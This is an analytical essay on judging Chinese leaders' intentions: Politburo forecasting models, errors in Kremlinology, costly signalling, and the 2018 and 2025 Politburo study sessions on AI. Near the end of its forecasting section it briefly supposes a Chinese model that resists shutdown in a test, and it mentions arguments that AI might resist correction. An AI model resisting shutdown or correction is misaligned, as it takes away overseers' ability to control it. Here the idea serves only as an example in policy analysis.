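Forecasts of who will join the Politburo are valuable because anyone can check them. To forecast the 2017 Politburo, Jonghyuk Lee and Victor Shih trained algorithms on the five congresses from 1992 to 2012, using more than eighty facts about each official. *Xi Jinping will Break the Previous Pattern of Political Selection*, which Lee published during the 2017 congress, listed fourteen names, and three of them got in. It also named seven associates of Xi whom the model had scored lower because they lacked the usual range of experience, and six of them got in.

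Lee had said he expected the result to differ from the list, which showed whom the Party would have chosen if it had followed precedent. The gap between the two is a sensible measure of how far Xi departed from precedent. But it also means that a model built on past congresses failed when the rules changed, which is when a forecast would have been most useful.

*Machine Learning Predictions on the 20th Politburo Standing Committee* (Lee, 2022) ranked the nine Politburo members young enough to move up to the Standing Committee, using a new model trained only on promotions under Xi. In testing, given a random pair of officials, one promoted and one not, the model scored the promoted official higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

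The model's top four were Li Xi, Li Qiang, Chen Min'er and Cai Qi. Four of the nine did join the Standing Committee that October, and three of them were on this list. The fourth was Ding Xuexiang, whom the model had ranked seventh with a 3% chance. (MacroPolo's *The Committee*, a database of Standing Committee members, has their careers.)

The model picked three of the four winners, but random guessing among Xi's known followers would have done nearly as well. Lee notes that six of the nine candidates were already known as his followers. All four winners came from those six. Four names drawn at random from the six would have included 2.7 winners on average, and at least three 60% of the time. The model's probabilities were also much too low. They add up to 91.5%, which would mean about one promotion among the nine candidates, not four.

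The full version of the study, *Machine-learning applications to authoritarian selections* (Lee 2023), covers 18,179 officials from 1982 to 2020. It reports predictions about 20% more accurate than those of a conventional statistical model. That comparison is fair for deciding which technique works better, but judging whether either works well requires the kind of baseline that George's 81% lacked, which here is the accuracy of a person predicting without a model.

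When promotions are rare, a forecaster can be right most of the time without identifying a single rising official. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) found that China's provincial leaders had a 7% chance of promotion in any given year from 1993 to 2009, so someone who predicted every year that nobody would be promoted would have been right 93% of the time. The same problem arises whenever most posts are easy to predict. Wu (2019), in *Uncovering Political Promotion in China*, predicted the final rank of 4,057 officials with 72% accuracy, and a more complex model did worse, at 65%. To judge either figure, a reader would need to know how accurate it would be to predict the most common rank for every official.

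A model that does well on past data can also predict the next congress poorly. In *A Data-driven Assessment of the CPC Leadership*, Lee used a model that correctly identified past promotions at the vice-ministerial level 88% of the time. He combined it with his own judgement to suggest eight new members for the 2022 Politburo. Only one of them, Chen Jining, was appointed that year, and another, General Zhang Shengmin, was not appointed until October 2026. Lee had relied on two conventions, that one seat goes to a woman and that nobody over 67 gets a new term. Xi broke both by appointing no women and keeping Zhang Youxia, who was 72.

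Forecasters who work without algorithms face the same questions. *How We Fared* (2022), the consultancy SinoInsider's review of its own forecast for that congress, reports 5 correct names out of 7 for the Standing Committee, 16 out of 24 for the Politburo and 160 out of 205 for the Central Committee. Few China watchers publish anything so easy to check. But one of the five was Xi himself, and the list's title, "Normal General Secretary Version 1", suggests that SinoInsider made other lists. Reporting only the best score from several lists would overstate a firm's accuracy.

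### Xi the reformer

In 2012, observers could predict without a model that Xi would be the next leader, because he had been the presumed heir for about five years. Predicting what he would do in office mattered more, and many foreign observers expected him to be a reformer.

In a January 2013 column, Nicholas Kristof of the *New York Times*, a former Beijing correspondent, made unusually specific predictions about Xi. He wrote that Xi would lead a revival of economic reform and probably some political easing, and that on Xi's watch Mao's body would be moved out of Tiananmen Square and Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, would be freed. At most one of these four predictions has come true. The Party did announce ambitious economic reforms in November 2013, though how much came of them is disputable. Political controls have tightened greatly, Mao's body is still in the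 square, and Liu died in custody in 2017.

Kristof had said he might be wrong, and he deserves credit for making testable predictions. His reasoning, typical of the time, was that Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, had been a pioneer of economic reform in Guangdong and that Xi's daughter was studying at Harvard. Both facts were true but turned out to be weak evidence of what Xi believed. The forecast still had some basis, because reformers may well have supported Xi at first, with conservatives becoming his main backers only later. If so, the analysts were right about his coalition but wrong about his policies.

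### Absent, removed, unexplained

In September 2022 Xi returned from a summit in Uzbekistan and did not appear in public for more than a week. False rumours spread that there had been a coup and that the army was holding him under house arrest. He then appeared at an exhibition in Beijing, and the following month he began a third term as General Secretary. China still quarantined people arriving from abroad, which probably explains his absence.

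Solin estimated that Chinese officials and ordinary people had reported Mao's death at least twenty times since the mid-1950s. Some China watchers had even tentatively concluded in writing that he was dying. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese leader disappears from public view for ten days three times a year for harmless reasons, and that a coup happens once in fifty years. There would be 150 harmless absences for every one caused by a coup, so an absence alone would put the chance of a coup below 1%.

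Absences have been much more informative about ministers. In 2023, anyone who guessed after three weeks that the missing foreign and defence ministers were in trouble was right. Qin Gang, the foreign minister, was last seen at work on 25 June and lost his post a month later. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, disappeared from public view at the end of August and lost his post in October.

It was harder to tell why they were in trouble. The foreign ministry at first cited Qin's health, while rumours ranged from an affair to a leak of secrets. In July 2024 the Central Committee accepted Qin's resignation and still called him "comrade", but it confirmed Li's expulsion from the Party for serious violations of discipline and law. So the leaders probably considered Qin's offence, whatever it was, less serious than Li's.

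Attendants steered Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, from his seat beside Xi and out of the closing session of the October 2022 congress, on camera. The Lowy Institute commentary on the return of Pekingology gives two possible explanations: Hu was unwell, or Xi was displaying his dominance. Xinhua said Hu was unwell. Video also shows another leader taking papers away from Hu shortly before he left, which could suggest that they were quarrelling over the contents or that Hu was confused. Hu appeared in public again that December, at a farewell ceremony for Jiang Zemin, so this was not a purge of the usual sort. But the new Politburo did not include Hu Chunhua, his best-known protégé. The published list of members was better evidence of Hu Jintao's lost influence than the video.

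The purges of senior generals matter more, but outsiders understand them no better. They became visible in the summer of 2023, when Xi replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. He did so a week after a Politburo study session on military governance. Six generals had joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in October 2022. By September 2026 the Party had expelled five of them, including Li Shangfu, Miao Hua and Zhang Youxia. The only one left was Zhang Shengmin, who had run the military's anti-corruption body.

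Some analysts take the purge of senior officers as proof that Xi can remove anybody. Others see a leader who can't trust officers he picked himself. Corruption, disloyalty, feuds between generals and doubts about the army's readiness would all produce the same announcements, and more than one may be true. The evidence does make it hard to believe exile commentators' 2025 claim that Zhang Youxia had taken control of the army from Xi.

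### When the records come out

Historians have since checked some older cases against memoirs and internal documents, and the accounts written at the time have held up badly. Lin Biao is the best-known example. In the usual story he was an ambitious soldier who built a military faction and challenged Mao. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996), used Party histories and interviews to describe a sickly and reluctant politician who mostly tried to find out what Mao wanted and then supported it. China watchers were right that he was Mao's designated heir, but wrong that he was a rival with his own programme.

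Joseph Torigian, a historian of Soviet and Chinese elite politics, thinks this is the normal pattern. He says in *Elite CCP Power Struggles*, an interview with Schneider (2023), that personal antagonism, prestige earned in the revolution, compromising information and control of the army and police counted for more than policy in the struggles after Stalin's and Mao's deaths. The new evidence on those struggles, he says, does not show factions competing over policy. He also cites Teiwes's finding that most of what people wrote about Chinese elite politics as it happened was wrong.

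Torigian's main Chinese case is the contest between Deng and Hua Guofeng, Mao's immediate successor. He argues that the two hardly differed on policy, whereas most accounts have Hua clinging to Mao's legacy until Deng the reformer defeated him. Hua was bringing purged veterans back to work, and he approved the special economic zones usually credited to Deng. Torigian thinks the pledge to uphold all of Mao's decisions was meant to hold the Party together while policies changed. Chan and Zhong read the *People's Daily* of 1977 and 1978 as a Maoist line giving way to a reformist one. They got the timing of the reforms right, but if Torigian is correct, they misread the motives.

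In *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?*, a review of a new biography of Peng, Mao's one-time enforcer, Torigian (2026) also warns against expecting Party officials to break ranks today.

Torigian's critique has limits. "Most of what was written was wrong" is a judgement rather than a count, and succession struggles are among the hardest things for an outsider to follow. His own sources are, in his words, a "dog's breakfast" of leaked documents, memoirs and books published in Hong Kong, and they don't settle everything. Party historians he has talked to still disagree, for example, about whether Deng invaded Vietnam in 1979 mainly to weaken Hua.

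*The Kremlin Then, Zhongnanhai Now* (Conquest, 2018) reprints a 1962 essay in which Robert Conquest, a historian of the Soviet Union, defended the method. He argued that anyone who talks about Soviet politics has to make assumptions about who is allied with whom, and that the alternative to making them carefully is guessing. Working only from public facts, he had suggested that Khrushchev's 1956 speech denouncing Stalin was a late and reluctant compromise, and that Khrushchev's side might have threatened to bypass their colleagues and take the matter to the party congress. In 1961 Khrushchev told another congress that they had done exactly this. The inference was impressive, but Conquest chose the example from his own book, so it shows that such inferences can succeed, not how often they do.

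Like Torigian, Conquest thought that Soviet leaders fought over power and used policies against their rivals. Khrushchev beat Malenkov by backing hard-line policies, then moved toward softer ones himself. If so, an analyst may be able to tell from appointments and rankings who is winning, but should be very wary of inferring what the winner thinks.

### From office-holders to opinions

Lee's models use more than 250 facts about each official, covering biography, career, faction and connections, but no opinions, which seriously limits what they can show about how China's leaders see AI. Chen Jining, the one successful pick of 2022, is an environmental engineer and a former president of Tsinghua. He could presumably follow a technical argument about why an AI system might resist correction, but his career doesn't show whether anyone has put that argument to him or whether he found it convincing.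 The scientists who advise the leadership are a better guide to whether he has heard it than any seating plan.

Labels such as "reformer" or "hardliner" don't help much either. Conquest points out that a leader's policies need not be consistent. In 1962 Khrushchev was at his most liberal at home, but he also put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which was riskier than anything Stalin had tried abroad. AI risk is a newer issue than domestic reform or foreign policy, and there is no obvious reason for Xi's loyalists to agree about it.

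Khrushchev also had strong opinions about biology. He protected Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Lysenko lost his hold on Soviet science only after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Rush's capital letter was good evidence that Khrushchev's opinions would soon matter a great deal, but outsiders had to read his speeches on farming to learn what those opinions were.

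## Why do careful analysts of closed regimes go wrong?

Analysts who misread closed regimes have often been experienced and well informed. They tend to make a few recognisable mistakes. One of the best-documented mistakes was about Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

### Assuming the other side reasons as you do

On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies completed a formal estimate of the Soviet arms build-up in Cuba. They concluded that Moscow was unlikely to send long-range missiles. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites.

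Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates at the CIA, reviewed the analysts' reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Kent wrote that they had no direct evidence of missiles in Cuba, so they asked what would make sense for the Soviet Union. Its leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts reasoned that Moscow must know how outraged Americans were at having a communist government so close by. They concluded that sending missiles would be a reckless gamble and did not expect the Soviets to take it.

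This looks like mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that someone else thinks as you do when evidence of their thinking is missing. *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense of SNIE 85-3-62*, a later article published by the CIA, lists it among the errors that turn up in the agency's reviews of its failures, but concludes that the 1962 drafters did not make every error on the list.

Kent was irritated by the charge that his analysts had failed to see the world as Soviet leaders did. The agency employed experts on the Soviet Union to do exactly that, and he thought they didn't need to be told. He wrote that they missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Khrushchev had misjudged how the United States would react, which the analysts had judged correctly.

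Even on this defence, much of the charge holds, because the analysts had assumed that Khrushchev understood American opinion as they did. Kent later wondered whether the Soviet ambassador had reported the mood in Washington accurately and Moscow had ignored him because his reports did not come from a secret source.

Role-playing may not help much. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former communists. The staff soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions that Khrushchev would never have considered.

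People can make the same mistake about AI by inferring Xi's views from their own instead of from evidence about him. A researcher who finds the argument about loss of control convincing may assume that Xi, who trained as a chemical engineer and has good advisers, must find it convincing too, while one who thinks it is science fiction may assume that Chinese officials bring it up only to please foreigners.

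### Routine wording, remembered hits and repeated copies

In October 2020 Xi told a group of marines in Guangdong to put their minds and energy into preparing for war. Tension over Taiwan was high, and the remark made headlines abroad. But Xi had told the military command for southern China much the same thing in October 2018, and China did not go to war after either visit. He regularly calls for combat readiness when he visits troops, so it would have been more newsworthy if he had not done so.

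Memory also distorts the record. Many people remember the Cuban missile crisis as a triumph for American intelligence because the photographs arrived in time for President Kennedy to act. An article on the History News Network argues that scholars have played down an equally stunning failure to warn him beforehand. John McCone, the head of the CIA, deserves some credit for suspecting that the missiles were coming, but we can't judge how reliable his hunches were without knowing how many were wrong.

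Hindsight also makes evidence look clearer than it was. In the six months before the photographs, the CIA had collected more than a thousand reports from human observers in Cuba. Its inspector general later found eight that could be connected to the missiles. Kent thought at most three of them should have made anyone stop and think, and none of those three had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. Someone who reads only the eight reports will struggle to see how the analysts missed the missiles.

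Many reports can also come from very little evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on the claims of one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, about mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. He later admitted he had made the story up.

Analysts can easily mistake repetition in Chinese official language for separate evidence, because the Party wants officials to repeat its set phrases. Suppose Xi says in a speech that AI must remain controllable, and four ministries, twenty provincial newspapers and a diplomat then use the same words. Together, these statements are only one piece of evidence about what Xi thinks. The repetition shows that officials consider the phrase important enough to copy, which may matter for policy.

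### Looking for a view that may not exist

Kent distinguished between facts that someone in Moscow knew, such as the number of Soviet bombers, and matters that nobody knew because nobody had decided them. Soviet leaders might have agreed to go another year without a plan, or might make one and then drop it. To illustrate this, he suggested asking a friend about next year's holiday, writing down the answer and asking again a year later.

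The Soviet leadership did something similar during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. On 30 October it agreed to withdraw its troops from Hungary and declared that it was ready to negotiate about their presence. The next day it decided to invade instead. Notes from the meetings, which became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, suggest that the first decision was probably sincere. An analyst who heard the 30 October meeting could have reported the leaders' intentions accurately, but the report would have been out of date a day later.

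China's leaders may have no settled view on whether people could lose control of AI. The members of the Standing Committee may disagree, or may never have discussed it at length. If so, official texts may seem to contradict each other because the leadership is undecided, and an analyst who keeps looking for a hidden position behind them will eventually invent one.

### Signals, indices and deception

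In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided evidence about an actor into signals, which the actor can easily send whether or not they are true, and indices, which are hard to fake because they demand too much of the actor or are too much a part of what it is. If a government says it wants peace, that is a signal, but if it also sends its reservists home, that is closer to an index. In *Robert Jervis*, a survey of Jervis's work, Snyder writes that scholars now commonly call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals".

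Jervis also studied how governments manipulate indices. In 1944 the Allies wanted Germany to believe that their main landing in France would be at Calais. Even after landing in Normandy, they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German high command took the Normandy landing for a feint and kept nineteen divisions near Calais.

Bombing raids take a lot of resources, so it was reasonable for the Germans to treat the raids on Calais as evidence that the Allies would land there. But the Allies were willing to use those resources because a successful deception was worth much more. The Germans needed to ask whether an enemy who was not planning to land at Calais would also have bombed it.

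### A worried government and an unworried one

Suppose a government is one of two types. The worried type believes that people could lose control of AI, and the unworried type does not. Outsiders don't know which type they are dealing with and see only what the government says and does.

A worried government and an unworried one can both give a speech about AI safety. The speech has no downside and earns a little goodwill abroad, worth 1 in some invented unit. Either government could also delay its companies' best models for six months of safety tests, which would sacrifice growth worth 10 and earn goodwill worth 4. The worried government values the reduction in risk at 15, while the unworried one, which cares only about avoiding a few embarrassing faults, values it at 1.

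| What the government could do | Net gain if worried | Net gain if unworried | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a speech on AI safety | +1 | +1 | Both |
| Delay its best models | 15 + 4 − 10 = +9 | 1 + 4 − 10 = −5 | Only the worried type |
| Delay them in return for American chips worth 8 | 15 + 4 + 8 − 10 = +17 | 1 + 4 + 8 − 10 = +3 | Both |
| Delay them while foreign rivals race ahead, which doubles the cost | 15 + 4 − 20 = −1 | 1 + 4 − 20 = −15 | Neither |

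Outsiders can infer from the unrewarded delay that a government is worried, because only a worried government would choose it. They can't infer this from the speech, since an unworried government could give the same one. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states the general rule that a credible signal must leave a dishonest sender worse off, though not necessarily an honest one.

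If the United States offers chips in return for a delay, it may get the delay, but it can no longer infer from it that China's government is worried. When rivals are racing ahead, even a worried government does nothing, so inaction is weak evidence that it doesn't care. Yoder thinks states that want to reassure others often face this problem, because the most prominent ways of doing so leave them more vulnerable.

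Outsiders may also misjudge which concern led a government to act. A government that cared only about censorship might delay the same models to remove political content. If it valued the removal at 12, it would accept losing 10 from the delay, even with no fear of losing control.

A delay that the government tried to keep secret would be better evidence than one it announced. Without the goodwill from an announcement, a worried government would still gain 5 by delaying, while an unworried one would lose 9. However, outsiders rarely find out about secret delays.

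Diplomatic statements can be informative even when no action backs them. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a formal model of bargaining in which a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about an issue has a reason not to pretend otherwise. Beijing would risk such damage if it threatened to break off trade talks unless American companies stopped work on self-improving AI, but it risks nothing by saying that AI should benefit humanity.

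### Costly signals about AI

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by researchers at a policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid from the start, for example by building test facilities or requiring companies to register their algorithms.
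- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back depending on what it does later. Investment in models whose workings people can understand is one example.

The classification comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

CSET's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" and companies' release of language models. CSET acknowledges that some signals are unintentional and others confuse their audience.

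The classification is a useful checklist for China, but a costly act can still be poor evidence that leaders worry about losing control of AI. China's algorithm registration system fits the definition of a sunk cost, but the Party built it largely to control information. Tying hands may also be less convincing in a country where voters can't remove a leader who breaks a promise and the press can't criticise him, though foreign governments, and perhaps other Party leaders, could still penalise him.

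Work since 2023 has mostly made the problem look harder. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that states can cheaply repurpose civilian AI models for military use, which makes it difficult to tell why another state is developing them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. A commitment made today has to hold after AI has changed the balance of power, when a penalty that now seems large might seem trivial. The standard models also assume that a government's character stays fixed, but leaders are replaced or change their minds.

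Both problems apply to Chinese commitments too. If China promised, while behind the United States, to limit some dangerous kind of AI research, outsiders would learn little about what it would do after catching up. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where an adversary starts out unsure of the other side's intentions, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

### Leaders and intelligence agencies look at different things

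Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* examines how observers actually weighed evidence, rather than how the theory says they should, in three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. For an article based on the same research, Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

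She found that political leaders relied heavily on their own expectations and on vivid personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, which he could easily give without meaning them. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change Reagan's mind about the Soviet Union, and in that case the personal impression was a good guide.

Leaders also disagreed about how to interpret acts that plainly required sacrifices. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's view of Moscow, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was equally unmoved by Gorbachev's concessions.

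Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin, reasoning in much the same way, correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939 because he expected the German army to be at its most efficient then.

The American agencies sometimes reasoned in a circle, which is another way of counting one piece of evidence twice. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, and then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

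Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or agencies were more accurate, so we can't use her findings to decide whom to believe. All three of her cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because dictatorships have not opened enough of their archives. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs may have counted weapons simply because that was their job. Her theory also can't predict when a leader will change his mind, which makes it easier to fit to events afterwards.

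A defender of costly signalling could add that Vance and Weinberger reasoned badly, and that the theory is still the right advice. That seems logically fair to me, but a government choosing which signals to send has to deal with people who reason like Vance and Weinberger.

These habits could also distort American assessments of Beijing. An official who met Xi in September 2026 and came away convinced he was sincere about AI would be relying on the same kind of evidence that misled Chamberlain. An agency that judged China's intentions by counting its chips and data centres would repeat the British chiefs' approach, and would learn little about whether anyone in Beijing feared what the chips might produce.

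### What has improved such judgements

Expertise alone does not seem to prevent mistakes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over many years. On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

Short training improves forecasts a little. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before.

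The researchers used Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In the simplest version, someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The trained volunteers' scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's in each of the four years. The gain was modest but took little effort, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused it.

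Professional analysts can also forecast well. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against later events. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't, and the probabilities they gave were, if anything, too cautious. They did better on easier questions, so the result may not hold for the hardest judgements about closed regimes.

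Most of this research concerns questions with a clear answer and a deadline. Nobody can score a forecast that Xi is privately worried about AI, because the answer may never become known. But analysts who believe he is worried can say what they expect him to do about it, and by when.

For example, analysts could forecast whether the Politburo will hold a study session on AI next year. It has held two in the fourteen years since Xi took over, a base rate of about one in seven. A forecaster might reasonably go higher, because AI has become much more important. It would be more revealing to forecast whether, by the end of 2028, Beijing will block the release of a Chinese model because it resisted being shut down in a test. An analyst who thinks the leadership is seriously worried should give that a noticeably higher probability than one who thinks it is not, and both can later check their forecasts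 against what happened.

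## What do Politburo study sessions reveal, and what did the two on AI say?

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Both times, members heard a professor's lecture, discussed it and listened to closing remarks by Xi. Xinhua published a readout of each session. Xi seldom speaks about AI at such length, so specialists studied the second readout closely. They disagreed about how worried he was, partly because they relied on different sentences of it.

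### From topic to readout

Hu Jintao started the sessions in December 2002, shortly after becoming General Secretary. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore 2020) describes two ways for a topic to reach the agenda. A Politburo member can suggest one from the policy area they oversee, or a Party office, leading group or policy institute can submit one. The General Secretary presumably makes the final choice. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart 2021) points out that Xi also chairs many of the leading groups, which gives him influence over the proposals.

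According to China Daily (2011), a state newspaper, the Central Committee's General Office assigns a topic to a university or institute three to six months before a study session, and the institution usually nominates the speaker. The Party's policy research office presumably vets both the speaker and the text. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in 2004, recalled spending four months and several mock seminars on a 45-minute talk. An anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk mentions as many as three dress rehearsals, and there are requirements for the lecturer's tone and speed. A lecturer is therefore unlikely to present anything that Xi's staff have not already read.

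The sessions usually take place in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing. The lecturer sits at one end of an oval table, facing the General Secretary, with ministers and Politburo members between them in order of rank. Under the format from Hu's time, the lecture lasts about 80 minutes, questions and discussion 30, and the General Secretary's remarks 10. Xi sometimes speaks for much longer. His remarks at his first session, in November 2012, came to almost 7,000 Chinese characters, which Gore estimates would take 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud.

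It is hard to say how much the leaders learn. Zhang Li, an education ministry researcher who lectured in 2006, remembered a heated discussion about rural schools and believed it had contributed to bigger subsidies for poor pupils, though lecturers may overrate their own influence. Gore thinks the sessions were closer to real learning under Hu and have become more of a "political charade" under Xi. Academics gave every lecture in Hu's first term, while Xi invited 35 officials, executives and other non-academics in his first term. Xi also speaks as a higher authority than the lecturer on some subjects.

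Xinhua's readouts name the topic and the lecturer and summarise parts of the General Secretary's remarks, but they leave out the lecture and the discussion. Xi may therefore have talked about a subject that a readout doesn't mention. The Party occasionally publishes the full remarks later, as it did in August 2020 with a speech on Marxist economics that Xi had given in November 2015.

The official list of study sessions may be incomplete. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, which covers the current Politburo, jumps from the twelfth session, in February 2024, to the fourteenth, in May. The thirteenth may have been secret, or the gap may be a clerical error. Secrecy would have a precedent, since the Party's commission for deepening reform met 29 times between the 2017 and 2022 congresses but publicised only 27 of the meetings, according to the consultancy Trivium China (2025).

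### Why predictions are easy to find afterwards

Hart counted 151 study sessions up to June 2021. The current Politburo, which took office in October 2022, held its 27th in July 2026, according to Xinhua. That makes at least 178 sessions. The true total is probably nearer 190, because the Politburo has usually held about eight a year and 178 leaves out the sixteen months between June 2021 and October 2022.

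The session on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, is one of the better examples of a session that pointed to later policy. In October 2019 Xi told the Politburo to treat blockchain as an important breakthrough for independent innovation. In June 2021 the industry ministry and the internet regulator issued guidance promoting the technology, and cited his speech. This doesn't establish that the speech led to the guidance, which came twenty months later. Chinese ministries routinely cite Xi when he has said something relevant, so the citation shows only that they knew about the speech.

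The most dramatic example is the session of 24 July 2023 on military governance, a week before the Rocket Force purge. ChinaTalk also connects it with the removal of nine generals that December and more in 2024. The timing looks less remarkable given that the Politburo studied a military subject in late July, shortly before Army Day on 1 August, every year from 2016 to 2020 and again in 2024 and 2026. A military session that week was therefore likely whether or not Xi was planning a purge. The theme of "governance" may have been a hint, but the lecturer ran an institute of military law, and it would have been hard to predict from this that missile commanders would be purged.

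Policy often comes before the study session. The Politburo studied sport two weeks before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. It studied national security in April 2014, ten days after Xi announced a new security doctrine. The first AI session came more than a year after the government published its national AI plan. In such cases, an outsider could more easily have predicted the session from the policy than the reverse.

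Nobody seems to have counted the sessions after which little changed, and many would be hard to classify. It is unclear, for example, what should have followed the September 2020 session on archaeology. The 2018 AI session is easier to check. Xi called for laws and ethical rules to keep AI development healthy, but the first rules on algorithms came more than three years later and dealt with recommendation feeds. An analyst who had expected quick legislation on the dangers of AI would have been wrong.

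Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese ministries publish a major document within two years on half of all topics of the kind the Politburo studies, whether or not it holds a session on them. About 89 of 178 sessions would then appear to predict policy, even if the sessions had no effect on it. A proper test would compare the topics the Politburo studied with equally important ones it did not.

Counts of study session topics over many years depend on how the counter classifies them. Hart finds no session explicitly on foreign affairs under Hu and six under Xi, and concludes that Xi has given foreign affairs more weight. Gore puts 11 of Hu's sessions in a category called "global issues" and only 4 of Xi's, and concludes that Xi has given global issues less weight. They agree more on technology. Gore counts three sessions on science and technology under Hu and six under Xi by October 2020,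 and Hart notes that Xi's sessions dealt with specific technologies, such as big data, blockchain and quantum science. A session on AI therefore looks less unusual under Xi than it would have under Hu.

The sessions are better evidence of what Xi wants officials to pay attention to than of what he fears. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that within days of the April 2025 session, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. The Center for Strategic Translation, which publishes a glossary of Party terms, thinks topics are chosen partly to signal priorities to officials and partly to educate the Politburo. But officials can carry out Xi's instructions, and outsiders can read them, without knowing what he fears.

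### What changed between 2018 and 2025

Both readouts are available in English, in *Translation* (2018) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, and *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* from CSIS, an American think tank.

| | October 2018 (lecturer: Gao Wen, Peking University) | April 2025 (lecturer: Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University) |
|---|---|---|
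| Subject | The current state of AI and its trends | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Importance | A "strategic technology" in a new industrial revolution | The same |
| Weak points | China must have core technologies in its own hands | The same, but with high-end chips and basic software named |
| Uses | Industry, schools, medicine, smart cities, public security | Industry and scientific research, with "application-oriented" in the headline |
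| Risk | "Potential risks" to analyse and prevent | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Response | Research on legal, ethical and social issues, then laws and ethical rules | Faster work on laws and ethical rules, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | AI that is safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | The same |
| Other countries | Competition in science and technology | Competition, help for the Global South, and a global governance framework |

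Much of the second readout repeats the first, including the formula "safe, reliable and controllable". As usual, it is unclear whether *anquan* means safety or security. In 2025 Xi also called for "autonomous, controllable" hardware and software, where "controllable" plainly meant that foreigners should not be able to cut off the supply. So at most one of the readout's two uses of the word could express worry about losing control of AI.

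Supervision was new to the official subject, and the adjective "unprecedented" was also new. Xi said in a single sentence that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. Chinese officials like balanced pairs of this kind, so he may have called the risks unprecedented partly to match the opportunities. Still, he didn't have to include the second half, and he could have used "potential risks" again.

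The 2018 sentence on risk also mentioned protecting people's interests and national security, but the 2025 paragraph does not indicate who or what is in danger.

Risk makes up a larger share of Xi's reported remarks in the second readout, but only because the rest of the remarks are shorter. By a rough count of the English translations, the passages on risk, law and ethics take up 75 of about 1,040 words in 2018, or 7%, and 64 of about 530 in 2025, or 12%. In 2025 risk got its own paragraph, which is unusual in such a document, but it is the shortest of the six. The paragraphs on core technology, on industry and data, and on funding and talent each run to about 85 words. The headline is about self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly development", and mentions neither risk nor safety.

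The call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is the most concrete thing Xi said about risk, and it goes beyond anything in the 2018 readout. It also closely resembles what Chinese officials say about floods and earthquakes. At a session on natural disasters a year later, recorded in CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asked for stronger monitoring and early warning and better emergency plans. But he also spoke of "catastrophic disasters", called for "extreme-scenario thinking" and told officials to stop putting development ahead of safety. The Party evidently has words for catastrophe but did not use them in public about AI. This may be because natural disasters strike China every year, so Xi can be specific about them without speculating, or because he doesn't think of AI as that kind of threat.

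The 2025 readout does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. It also describes no accident, attack or loss of control. The general style of Party documents may not fully explain these omissions, because the 2018 readout was more specific. It named deep learning, the leading technique of the time, and listed "autonomous operation" among AI's new characteristics, without suggesting that this might be dangerous.

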